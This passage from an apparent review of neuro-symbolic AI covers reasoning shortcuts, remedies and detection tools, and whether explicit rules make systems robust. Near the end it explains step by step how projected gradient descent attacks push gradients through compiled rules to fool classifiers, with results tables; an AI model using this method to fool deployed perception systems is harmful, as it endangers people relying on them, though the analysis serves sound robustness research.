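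This example weakens one of the best arguments for explicit rules, that a programmer can change them without retraining the network. The change is safe only if the concepts mean what their names suggest, and the old rule may have given correct answers even if they didn't. Retraining can also spread the error. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes adding a stop sign to the car's concepts, with a rule to stop for it. The network may then learn to treat stop signs as the same thing as "red lights", a concept it had already learned incorrectly.

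A shortcut does no harm if the system only has to give accurate, rule-abiding outputs on the task it was trained for. If a factory only needs correct sums, it may not matter how its scanner reads each digit. The shortcut becomes a problem when someone reuses the concepts, changes the rules, or relies on the explanation.

### Counting the shortcuts

Such failures had already appeared in early work on neuro-symbolic systems. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, linked them formally to the optima of the loss function, where training can no longer reduce the loss. A fuller analysis by Marconato and colleagues in the same year gives a way to count the shortcuts in a task, assuming that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

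Let g be a true combination of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Let α(g) be the combination that the network outputs for it, and let β be the function by which the rules turn concepts into a label. The network gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

The intended solution, α(g) = g, always meets this condition. Every other map α that meets it is a shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the number of maps that meet the condition.

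If the network can learn any map and the training data contain every combination, the number of maps that fit the labels can be calculated one label at a time. When M combinations lead to the same label, the network can send each of them to any of the M without changing the label, which allows M^M choices. Multiplying these numbers over all labels gives the total. In the exclusive-or task, two combinations lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In the driving task, three of the four scenes mean "stop" and one means "go", so 3³ × 1 = 27 maps fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. For the sum of two digits, more than 10⁷⁸ maps fit.

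The condition contains four things a designer might change: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the maps the network can learn. The rules matter most. If a program computed 2a + b from two bits, each of the four combinations would give a different answer, and no shortcut would exist. But rules are often useful because they discard distinctions, as "stop for either" does.

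Switching frameworks doesn't help, because the number of deterministic shortcuts depends on the task. In a deterministic shortcut, the network always gives the same output for the same combination. Marconato and colleagues show that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all share the same ones. Other shortcuts spread probability over several readings. For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, under the same assumptions, these are all mixtures of deterministic shortcuts, so a task with no deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts of either kind.

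A large count shows only that shortcuts are available, so Marconato and colleagues also measured how often trained networks learn them. For each framework, they trained networks on data that contained every combination until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. When the network handled all the concepts together, every model learned a shortcut on the exclusive-or of three bits. On digit addition, the share that learned a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

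The share fell to zero on both tasks when the same network processed each bit or digit separately, which is how DeepProbLog normally reads digits. Pairs of identical digits show why. If two 3s must add up to 6, a network that reads every 3 the same way has to read them as 3s. This reasoning fails for the exclusive-or of two bits, because 0 ⊕ 0 and 1 ⊕ 1 are both 0, but it works for three bits, where three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1.

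*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reports a theorem by Wang and colleagues about this test. If one network classifies each of k items separately, and no two concepts give the same label when each is repeated k times, then the concept error is guaranteed to shrink as the label error does. The bound on the concept error is loose, since it is the k-th root of the label error, up to a constant. With two digits and a label error of 1%, the root is 10%. If the test fails, a network can make no label errors and still get every concept wrong.

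### What each remedy removes

Marconato and colleagues studied four main remedies. Concept labels identify what some of the images show. Training on several tasks requires the same concepts to work under several sets of rules. Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the image from the concepts and some information about style, so the first network cannot give two different concepts the same name. Disentanglement processes each object separately, so the reading of one cannot depend on another.

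Their formulas make it possible to compare the remedies on the exclusive-or of two bits:

| Remedy | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Reconstruction | 3 |
| Second task: whether both bits are 1 | 3 |
| Concept labels for the pairs (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 |
| Same network reads each bit separately | 1 |
| Separate reading and reconstruction | 1 |
| Separate reading and the second task | 0 |
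| Separate reading and a concept label for one 0 | 0 |

When the network reads each image separately, the one remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. Training the network to reconstruct the images cannot remove this shortcut, because a network that always uses the symbol "1" for a 0 can still redraw the 0 from that symbol. A single labelled image rules out the swap, as long as the network fits that label and all the others.

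Real training sets rarely contain every combination, and missing combinations create new shortcuts. In the MNIST-EvenOdd test, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, none of which mixed even and odd digits. The even digits appeared in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. A network can get all four right by reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7. The odd digits allow similar errors. Processing each digit separately does not help here, because the training data no longer contain pairs of identical digits.

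The table gives concept F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. All the models processed the digits separately. The entropy penalty, another remedy, rewards a network for using all the concept values about equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
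| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the frameworks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums while getting almost every digit wrong. Adding concept labels for only the digits 4 and 9 barely helped DeepProbLog until Marconato and colleagues also added the entropy penalty. In theory, those labels should have been enough, because once the 4 is fixed, the sums determine every other even digit, and fixing the 9 does the same for the odd digits. But the theory applies to networks that fit all their training data perfectly, and DeepProbLog's score of about 85 on the sums suggests that it did not.

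Training on several tasks worked much better in another small test. The training data contained only 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. A network can get all three sums right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. If the system must also predict the products, this reading fails because it gives 0 × 2 = 1. DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.0 with addition alone to 99.8 with both tasks. The choice of extra task matters, though. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example with two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, in which the system must also say whether the first digit is larger. A network can still get every answer right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

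Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Trained on the actions alone, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so a developer who looked only at the action score would have chosen the version with worse concepts. A low concept score does not by itself prove that the model uses a shortcut, since some concepts are hard to recognise. The fairer comparison is with a network trained only to recognise the concepts, which scored 60.3. About 20 points therefore seem to be lost because action labels alone do not constrain the concepts enough.

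Later work has added remedies but no general solution. One remedy trains the network to place new images near the right prototypes, which are a few labelled examples of each concept. This needs far fewer labels than annotating the whole data set, but it assumes that the images of each concept form a clear cluster. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists ten remedies and records where each has prevented all shortcuts. On BDD-OIA, four had failed, including concept labels and prototypes, and nobody had evaluated the other six. The evidence that remedies work therefore comes mostly from digits and other artificial images.

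### Detecting a shortcut

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a set of adjustable tasks prone to shortcuts, along with tools for measuring those shortcuts. The paper concludes that getting high-quality concepts is "a far-from-solved problem" for both neuro-symbolic and purely neural models.

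One of the tools, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a network. It writes the condition on α as a logical formula whose solutions are the maps that fit, then estimates the number of solutions with an approximate counter. The estimate assumes that the network processes concepts separately, because otherwise the formula becomes far too large. A designer can use the tool to compare two versions of a rule or to check whether an extra task would help.

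After training, the most direct check is to compare the network's concepts with concept labels on a test set. The suite includes the usual accuracy measures and one called concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − p / m

Here m is the number of possible concept combinations and p is the number the network outputs. The car that calls every pedestrian a red light outputs only two of its four combinations, "neither" and "red light", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The network that swaps 0 and 1 outputs all four combinations and has a collapse of 0, the best possible score, although all its concepts are wrong. Collapse is therefore useful only alongside concept accuracy.

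*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its main example, a network must match four inputs to four digits using addition constraints, and it can swap two of the digits without violating any constraint. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, this approach leads to a procedure that checks whether the constraints leave only the intended solution. A task can rule out every swap of two values and still have other shortcuts, so testing for swaps alone is not enough. Unlike countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts, the procedure determines only whether any exist.

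When no concept labels are available, developers can train several networks and compare them. If a task has many shortcuts, different networks will probably learn different ones. On a picture of a pedestrian, one may output "red light" and another "pedestrian", each with near certainty. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of about 0.5, a sign that the training data do not determine which is correct. If all the networks agree, they may be right, or they may all have learned the same shortcut.

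The uncertainty-aware methods build on this idea by trying to give a system low confidence in the concepts that its training does not determine and high confidence in the others. A method called bears does this with an ensemble of networks. A newer one, NeSyDM, uses a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates its output in many small steps.

A single DeepProbLog model has trouble expressing such doubt because it treats its concept predictions as independent. Suppose the input shows a pedestrian and the model gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each. The probability that neither is present is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so "stop" gets only 0.75. Giving either concept a probability of 1 would raise "stop" to 1, so training rewards a confident guess. An ensemble avoids this problem because each member can give "stop" a probability of 1 while different members base it on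 different concepts.

Expressing doubt can show people which concepts to label first, although it doesn't correct them. It could also warn an ambulance designer that the network does not reliably distinguish red lights from pedestrians.

### What an auditor has to check

Marra and colleagues treat shortcuts as part of a wider problem they call semantic alignment, which is ensuring that symbols have compatible meanings in the network and for the people who write the rules. Their example is an even weaker form of digit addition, in which the system receives three images and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy this by classifying every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

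The problem also affects formal guarantees. An engineer might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is true. The proof would still be valid if the network never output "pedestrian", but it would then give no protection to anyone crossing the road.

Marra and colleagues describe several ways to improve alignment, but each addresses only part of the problem. Direct concept labels work best when people can agree on a vocabulary, but they give up one of the field's main selling points, learning concepts from the final outputs alone. Pretrained vision-language models can supply the labels more cheaply, but those labels may include the models' own mistakes. Human ratings of a system's behaviour don't establish what its symbols mean, since a car can stop when it should but for the wrong reason.

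Correct answers that rest on wrong concepts do serious but limited damage to the case for transparency. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its trace reads "red light, therefore stop". From the log alone, an auditor will find a valid rule, a matching concept and a correct action, but can see the error at once if the picture is also available.

But somebody has to make the comparison, and people have little reason to when a shortcut produces correct answers. Users tend to look for an explanation when a system does something wrong. The symbols' names make a shortcut even easier to miss, because in an ordinary logic program a symbol does mean what the programmer says it means, and people may assume the same here.

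The choice of cases matters as well. If an auditor looks only at junctions where people are crossing in front of a red light, the output "red light" will be true every time. The useful pictures show one concept without the other, such as a pedestrian on an open road. An auditor can find such cases by looking for concepts that lead to the same output under the rules, which is much easier when the rules are readable. Somebody still has to label the pictures, which is the work that training on outputs alone was supposed to avoid.

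## What "robust by design" claims, and the argument for it

Reasoning shortcuts arise unintentionally. Robustness is a broader concern, covering how well a system keeps working when its inputs or training data get worse, whether by accident or through deliberate attack. Advocates often present robustness, like transparency, as a benefit of explicit rules.

### Who makes the claim

The claim has changed over time. In 2020, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb described the field as combining "robust learning in neural networks" with symbolic reasoning and explainability, so they credited the neural half with robustness. They probably meant the ability to learn from noisy data, which hand-written logic handles badly.

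When DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its programme on Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), it argued that machine learning lacks robustness, and that symbolic systems can offer assurance but cannot cope with the uncertainties of the real world. It wanted hybrids that would be "robust, assured, and therefore trustworthy". In one planned demonstration, an autonomous system would map a crowded city and help identify friendly, hostile and neutral groups.

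On its programme page, *ANSR*, DARPA counts a system as trustworthy only if it is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", which include deliberate attacks. But DARPA only "hypothesizes" that several limitations of machine learning come from ignoring background knowledge, and "posits" that neuro-symbolic hybrids will deliver robust inference. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams that would test the idea. The programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, said he believed the combination was "the key to achieving this trust", in a statement republished by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre.

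Research papers make similar claims. *Neurosymbolic AI – Why, What, and How* (2023) lists adversarial attacks and distribution shifts (differences between the training data and the data a system later receives) among the reasons neural networks fail. It recommends using background knowledge to set guardrails during training. Scaraggi and colleagues suggest that symbolic mechanisms for detecting new attacks can make intrusion detection systems more robust. They use "robust" to mean that the system catches more network attacks, which doesn't show that the detector itself would be hard to fool.

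The security industry makes a bolder version of this claim. In *An Introduction of Neuro-Symbolic AI and Its Significance for Cybersecurity*, a post on the RSA security conference's blog, Dommari lists "Strong and able to withstand attacks" among the benefits. He presents no experiment, but argues that attackers have a harder job because they must trick both a pattern-based layer and a rule-based one.

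The exact phrase "robust by design", which none of these statements uses, comes from Corallo and colleagues. They wrote in August 2026 that people frequently consider neuro-symbolic models "robust-by-design" and have therefore overlooked how the models behave under attack. Doubts also come from outside security research. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a Vanderbilt University project page, says the field's claimed advantages in performance and safety should hold for engineered systems, but adds that they "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

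### Three meanings of "robust"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different properties:

- The outputs never break the rules.
- The system stays accurate under natural noise and shift, such as fog, a worn camera or a new city.
- The system stays accurate when an adversary chooses the change.

A system can follow its rules perfectly and still fail. In thick fog, for example, the network in the car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian may detect neither. The program then correctly derives "go" from the rules and the reported concepts, and the car drives through a red light.

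Coping with natural noise does not guarantee resistance to an adversary either. As Corallo and colleagues point out, random noise isn't chosen to exploit the structure of a model, whereas an attacker's changes can be. Suppose a simple detector gives each of the 784 pixels in a digit image a weight of +1 or −1 and decides by the weighted total. If every pixel changes by 0.03, the limit that Richards and colleagues used in their digit tests, and the changes go up and down at random, most of them cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.03 × √784 = 0.84. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total the same way, which moves it by 0.03 × 784 = 23.5. That is 28 times as far, although each pixel has changed by the same amount. Real networks are more complicated than this detector, but the same reasoning helps explain why a model can withstand visible random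 noise and still fail after a change that people can hardly see.

Passing an adversarial test doesn't establish natural robustness, because fog can change many pixels by much more than 0.03. Each property therefore needs its own test. Strict rules can guarantee the first property without any experiment, which may be why people so easily assume the guarantee covers the other two.

### The argument for resistance to attack

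The argument that rules protect a system against an adversary seems to run as follows:

1. The rules exclude some outputs.
2. Attacks push the system towards excluded outputs.
3. The attacker cannot change the rules.
4. Therefore attacks fail.

Whether the rules exclude any outputs depends first on the design. A strict output layer or a logic program excludes outputs on every input, but rules that serve only as a training penalty exclude nothing at run time. *Neurosymbolic AI – Why, What, and How* recommends guardrails, which would also exclude nothing at run time if they are implemented as a penalty.

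Even a strict program may exclude very little, though. When a system adds two digits, every sum from 0 to 18 is possible. The sum 8 had probability zero in the earlier worked example, but an attacker who can alter both images could change the network's readings and make it possible. The rules exclude more when the attacker can't alter part of the input. If the second digit is certainly a 4, the sum must lie between 4 and 13, which rules out 9 of the 19 sums. Corallo and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, reachability, for predicting which backdoors can work.

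Attacks also don't always push towards outputs that the rules exclude. An attacker may want an excluded output, such as a command for a car to go forward and stop at once, and strict rules then block the attack. But many attackers only want the system to be wrong, and in most tasks the rules allow plenty of wrong answers. For example, the rules allow "go" at a junction where the network has missed the pedestrian. The usual evasion search doesn't need to take the rules into account separately. It lowers the probability of the right answer, and in a system like DeepProbLog that probability can move only to outputs the rules allow, so any wrong answer the search finds is consistent with the rules.

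Dommari's two layers raise a related problem. If the rule-based layer gets all its facts from the neural layer, an attacker who fools the network gets past both. His argument is much stronger when the rules use separate evidence. One of his examples is an alert about a privileged account that sends data from outside its normal location and accesses an unusual service. If the location comes from a server log that the attacker cannot alter, disguising the network traffic will not remove that fact, and the attacker would have to find another way in. The protection here comes from the independent source of information, and the rules are a convenient way to use it.

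The premise that the attacker can't change the rules is a reasonable starting point for some systems. Corallo and colleagues adopt it in their experiments, and a programmer's fixed addition rule is hard for an outsider to change. The premise is more doubtful when a system takes its knowledge from a database that other people edit, or when a language model writes new formulas for each question.

Finally, an attack that misses its target can still do harm. Suppose a system adds the digit in an image to a known 2, and an attacker wants the answer 13. No digit gives that sum, so the attack cannot reach its target. But if the altered image makes the network read a 3 as a 9, the system answers 11 instead of 5. A targeted measure counts this attack as a failure, even though the answer is wrong. At most, the argument shows that an attack cannot produce an output that the rules exclude for every set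 of concepts the attacker could cause. This guarantee is valuable when the excluded outputs are the dangerous ones, but it is a version of the first property and doesn't show that the system stays accurate.

### How a rule can spread the damage

Teso (2020) argued in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* that symbolic rules can even make an attack worse, because a constraint that links several predictions can spread an error from one to another.

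For example, suppose two cameras watch the same traffic light. Let A mean that the light is red according to the first camera, and B that it is red according to the second. A rule requires A and B to be equal, so either both are true or both are false. The network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8. To apply the rule, the system multiplies the two probabilities for each case, then divides each product by the sum of both products so that the results add up to 1.

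| Probability of B from the network | Both true | Both false | Probability of A after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (no attack) | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973 |
| 0.3 (weak attack) | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.794 |
| 0.01 (strong attack) | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | 0.009 / 0.108 = 0.083 |

Without an attack, the rule makes the system more confident, because the two cameras' readings support each other. In the strong attack, an attacker alters only the second camera's image and lowers B to 0.01. The first camera's network still outputs 0.9, but the rule lowers the probability of A to 0.083. Both readings are now wrong, whereas without the rule only the second would be.

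The weak attack has the opposite result. On its own, a value of 0.3 would make the second camera's reading wrong, but the rule uses the first camera's reading to correct it, and both end up at 0.794. Both readings become wrong only when B falls below 0.1, because the network is then more confident that B is false than that A is true. The rule makes the system follow whichever prediction is more confident. This helps against ordinary noise if noise tends to make a network less confident, but it is dangerous against an adversary, who can often make a network very confident in a wrong answer.

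Teso's example uses two images of digits from 1 to 4, with the rule that the digits must add up to 5. The first image shows a 1, which the network reads correctly with probability 0.9. The second shows a 4 but is so unclear that the network gives each digit a probability of about a quarter, with the 4 very slightly ahead. The rule raises the probability of the correct pair from about 0.226 to about 0.9. Now suppose a small change to the first image makes the network read it as a 2 with probability 0.9. A system without the rule outputs 2 and 4, so it gets one digit wrong. The system with the rule must output a pair that adds up to 5, so it outputs 2 and 3 and gets both wrong. Its confidence is again about 0.9, so the user can't detect the errors from the confidence alone.

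The rule in this example is true, and the system handles probabilities correctly. The damage occurs because the system forces its predictions to agree when one of them is false. Teso concludes that making a single network robust is not enough, since an error in any of the others can spread. Strengthening every network may not be enough either, because if an attacker fools one of them, even by luck, the error still spreads. He adds that access to the rules might help attackers find the smallest change that corrupts a chosen prediction.

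Teso presents the argument as a preliminary investigation with a toy example, so it shows that rules can spread damage but not how often they do in practice. The argument also applies most directly to systems that use a rule to revise their concepts. In ordinary digit addition with an unknown sum, changing the first image makes the sum wrong but does not affect how the system reads the second digit. Teso's case arises when the system already has knowledge that links the two digits, which is also when the knowledge is most useful.

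### Tests with damaged data and unfamiliar inputs

The evidence on natural robustness is more favourable but also mixed. In 2024, Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues tested whether rules help a network learn from damaged training data (*An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*). They used three standard datasets: 699 breast cancer examinations, 3,190 gene sequences and 48,842 census records. They deleted up to 95% of the training examples, added random noise, or changed up to 90% of the labels, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

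Rafanelli and colleagues compared an ordinary network with three ways of adding rules to it. KILL penalizes the network during training when it breaks the rules. KINS attaches extra modules that imitate the rules, and KBANN, the system from 1994, builds the whole network from them. None of the three keeps a fixed logic program between the network and its output, so the results apply more to rules that guide training than to DeepProbLog or Scallop.

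Each model's robustness score is its accuracy after damage divided by its accuracy before, multiplied by the size of the damage and averaged over all damage levels. The robustness gain is the score with rules divided by the score without them, so a value above 1 means the score was higher with rules. Each row below covers nine comparisons (three methods on each of three collections). The last column counts the comparisons in which a statistical test found a significant difference in accuracy, in either direction.

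| Damage to the training data | Gains above 1 | Lowest and highest gain | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted examples | 6 of 9 | 0.8425 and 1.0493 | 4 of 9 |
| Added noise | 3 of 9 | 0.9950 and 1.0145 | 0 of 9 |
| Changed labels | 4 of 9 | 0.9520 and 1.6749 | 1 of 9 |

The rules improved the score in 13 of the 27 comparisons, and in 24 of the 27 they changed it by at most 5%. The clearest pattern is that rules can partly make up for missing examples, which makes sense because they supply some of the information the examples would have given.

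On the gene sequences, KBANN with the same rules had both the highest gain of all when labels were wrong and the lowest gain of all when examples were missing. With 90% of the labels changed, it kept an accuracy of nearly 70%, while the other models fell to about 20%. But its accuracy fell quickly once 60% of the examples were gone. Rafanelli and colleagues explain that KBANN stays very close to its rules, which were good at identifying only one of the three classes. Staying close to the rules protected the network from false labels, but seems to have reduced its accuracy when it had too few examples to learn the other classes.

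A model can count as more robust on this measure despite being less accurate, because the measure compares how much of its original accuracy each model keeps. If an ordinary network falls from 0.90 to 0.81, it keeps 90% of its accuracy. A network with rules that falls from 0.80 to 0.76 keeps 95% and counts as more robust, although it is less accurate throughout. Similarly, KBANN had a gain of 1.0145 on noisy gene data, even though it was less accurate than the ordinary network except at high noise levels.

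Later papers can easily overstate such results. Corallo and colleagues, who are sceptical about security, cite the study by Rafanelli and colleagues as reporting benefits under data and label noise. But Rafanelli and colleagues concluded that the methods they tried were not enough to improve robustness to noise. They also tested random damage to the training set, not noisy inputs at run time.

Exact rules did better in a test where the inputs changed but the task stayed the same. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) tested vision-language models, which are networks that take both images and text, on three tasks: adding two rows of handwritten digits, computing the exclusive-or of a row of bits, and checking whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour. Chen and colleagues trained the models end to end on images with few objects and tested them on images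 with more. The exclusive-or images, for example, contained three, five or seven digits. The models became very accurate on the kind of image they had trained on but failed on images with more objects, even though the prompt stated the rule in plain language.

Chen and colleagues compared these models with their own system, VLC. Its vision-language model only names the objects in the picture, such as the numbers 640 and 280, and a logical circuit compiled from the rules then computes the answer, 920. VLC was consistently more accurate on the unfamiliar images than the alternatives. The robustness of two other neuro-symbolic systems, Prism and ViperGPT, varied from task to task. Prism leaves the reasoning to a language model, while ViperGPT has a language model write a program that calls other models. Larger vision-language models recognised objects better but did not necessarily reason better.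 VLC's advantage therefore seems to come from applying the rule exactly, not simply from separating perception from reasoning.

This is good evidence for natural robustness, although the kind of shift suits the method. Adding digits makes the reasoning longer without making each digit harder to read, and VLC has the correct rule from the start. Errors in perception still accumulate. A model that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, reads every digit correctly in 97% of images with three digits but only 93% of images with seven.

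A test on satellite images separated the two kinds of difficulty. *Neurosymbolic Inference on Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Text-to-Image Retrieval* (Mezzi, Burghouts and Kruithof, 2025) presents RUNE, a system that finds images matching a description, such as "six planes aligned and an isolated roundabout". A language model translates the description into logic, an object detector lists what is in each image, and Scallop calculates how well the two match. The paper compares RUNE mainly with neural models that match the whole description against the whole image.

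RUNE handled complex descriptions well. From the simplest to the most complex of five levels, its average recall (the share of relevant images it found) rose by 9.96%, and its average precision (the share of its results that were relevant) fell by 5.39%. For the general-purpose model LLaVA-1.6, recall fell by 20.13% and precision by 29.65%. The best version of RemoteCLIP, a neural model trained on satellite images, came close to RUNE, with recall rising by 5.86% and precision falling by 5.45%.

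The order changed when the images themselves were difficult. Mezzi and colleagues sorted the images by the share of objects that were hard to detect, and measured how much less often each system found the right image in the harder group. The drop was 15.17% for RUNE, 8.30% for the best version of RemoteCLIP and 44% for LLaVA. They attribute RUNE's drop to its reliance on the object detector. If the detector misses a harbour, RUNE's logic can't take it into account, while a model that compares whole images may still pick up other signs of the harbour.

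## Manipulated inputs: how standard systems perform

A detector may miss a harbour in a satellite picture because the picture is unclear. In an evasion attack, somebody slightly changes a clear picture to make the detector miss the harbour. With DeepProbLog and Scallop, the attacker can use the training gradients to search for such a change.

### From the answer back to the pixels

The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which changes an image in many small steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the formula for one step, which in simpler notation is:

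next x = Π [ x + α · sign(∂J/∂x) ]

Here x is the current image and J is the loss for the right answer. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, but the attacker keeps those fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. The gradient ∂J/∂x has one value per pixel, which shows how brightening that pixel slightly would affect the loss. The attack uses only the sign of each value to choose whether to brighten or darken the pixel, and changes every pixel by the same small amount, α. The operation Π then pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the permitted distance from its original brightness. The attacker calculates new gradients for the changed image and repeats the step.

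In a neuro-symbolic system, these gradients have to pass through the rules. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) explains why they can. The compiled diagram of the rules contains only multiplication, addition and, for each "not", subtraction from 1, which all have simple gradients. The diagram attaches to the end of the network like a few more layers, and the whole system fits into a standard file format for neural networks. Manginas and colleagues use this to check systems for safety, but it is just as useful for attacking them.

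The earlier addition example shows the calculation. The right answer, 7, had probability 0.74, and its gradients were 0.9 for reading the first image as a 3 and 0.1 for reading it as a 5. Suppose that brightening one pixel of that image slightly lowers the probability of a 3 by 0.002 and raises that of a 5 by the same amount. The probability of 7 then changes by

0.9 × (−0.002) + 0.1 × 0.002 = −0.0016

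The attack therefore brightens that pixel and darkens any pixel with the opposite effect. Many steps across hundreds of pixels might lower the probability of a 3 from 0.8 to 0.3 and raise that of a 5 from 0.2 to 0.7. The answer 7 then has probability 0.34 and the answer 9 has probability 0.63.

The rules also direct the attack to the concepts that affect the decision. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and its network is certain it sees a red light and no pedestrian. Changing only the pedestrian prediction cannot affect the decision, so the gradient for that prediction is zero and the attack targets only the red light prediction.

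A differentiable program automates all this, but an attacker doesn't need one. Anyone who knows the addition rule can work out that a single misread digit makes the sum wrong, and can attack the digit classifier directly.

### Scallop against neural models

Richards and colleagues compared neuro-symbolic models built with Scallop with purely neural models on six tasks. In each task, both models used the same backbone, the main part of the network that processes the image or sound. For the digit tasks, the neural model used two more learned layers to turn the backbone's output into an answer, while the neuro-symbolic model used a Scallop program.

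Two of the tasks used handwritten digits. The models had to add up the digits in two, three or five images, or count how many of the images showed a 3 or a 4. The other tasks were:

- CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a table of eleven concepts such as "has wheels" and "is mammal"
- LEAF-ID, in which the rules identify a leaf from its shape, margin and texture
- Common Voice Clips, in which the rules identify one of 13 spoken words from its phonemes, the basic sounds of speech
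- Pathfinder, in which the system decides whether a path connects two dots

In most of the image tasks, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.03. For leaves, Richards and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.007, because at 0.03 the models lost all their accuracy. For speech, the limit was 0.001. The attacks ran for 100 or 200 steps, except on Pathfinder, where they stopped after ten because the neuro-symbolic models were slow.

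The table gives percentages. "Lost" is the attack success rate, measured here as lost accuracy. "Left" is the remaining accuracy, inferred from the reported figures. The ranges cover Scallop models with different values of k, the number of proofs Scallop keeps for each answer.

| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, rules | Lost, neural | Lost, rules | Left, neural | Left, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
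| Sum, 2 images | 98.4 | 98.6 | 8.0 | 4.5–4.9 | 90.5 | 93.8–94.2 |
| Sum, 3 images | 97.5 | 97.8 | 18.1 | 6.6–6.7 | 79.9 | 91.2–91.3 |
| Sum, 5 images | 28.3 | 96.3–96.8 | 99.1 | 10.4–11.3 | 0.3 | 85.9–86.3 |
| Count, 2 images | 99.4 | 99.3 | 5.4 | 3.2–3.6 | 94.0 | 95.7–96.1 |
| Count, 3 images | 98.8 | 98.7–98.9 | 10.0 | 4.5–5.0 | 88.9 | 94.0–94.3 |
| Count, 5 images | 97.5 | 98.1–98.5 | 31.4 | 7.1–9.0 | 66.9 | 89.3–91.5 |
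| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 70.8–71.5 | 97.2 | 94.3–97.3 | 2.2 | 1.9–4.1 |
| Leaves | 86.3 | 80.9–85.0 | 60.0 | 67.9–78.6 | 34.5 | 18.2–26.0 |
| Speech | 86.2 | 84.8–87.7 | 66.4 | 81.0–86.9 | 29.0 | 11.1–16.2 |
| Pathfinder | 72.6 | 72.7–73.4 | 71.3 | 97.1–99.0 | 20.8 | 0.7–2.1 |

### Why exact rules helped with digits

The gap is widest for the sum of five digits, but it is also least informative there, because the neural model had not learned the task. It got only 28.3% of the sums right before the attack. Richards and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to the training data, which contains few very small or very large sums.

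Counting over five images is a much fairer test, because both kinds of model were almost equally accurate before the attack. The attack removed 31.4% of the neural model's accuracy and between 7.1% and 9.0% of the accuracy of the models with rules. The models with rules kept their advantage when Richards and colleagues cut the training data. With a quarter of the data and three images, both kinds of model reached 97.8% on the counting task, and the neural model then lost 12.0% of its accuracy under attack, compared with 7.5% for the model with rules.

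A little arithmetic on these results suggests where the advantage comes from. Suppose the attack succeeds on each image independently with the same probability q, and one success is enough to make the answer wrong. The share of accuracy lost over n images is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Solving for q gives the following percentages, using the Scallop models with k = 3:

| Images | Sum, neural | Sum, rules | Count, neural | Count, rules |
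|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | not learned | 2.2 | 7.3 | 1.9 |

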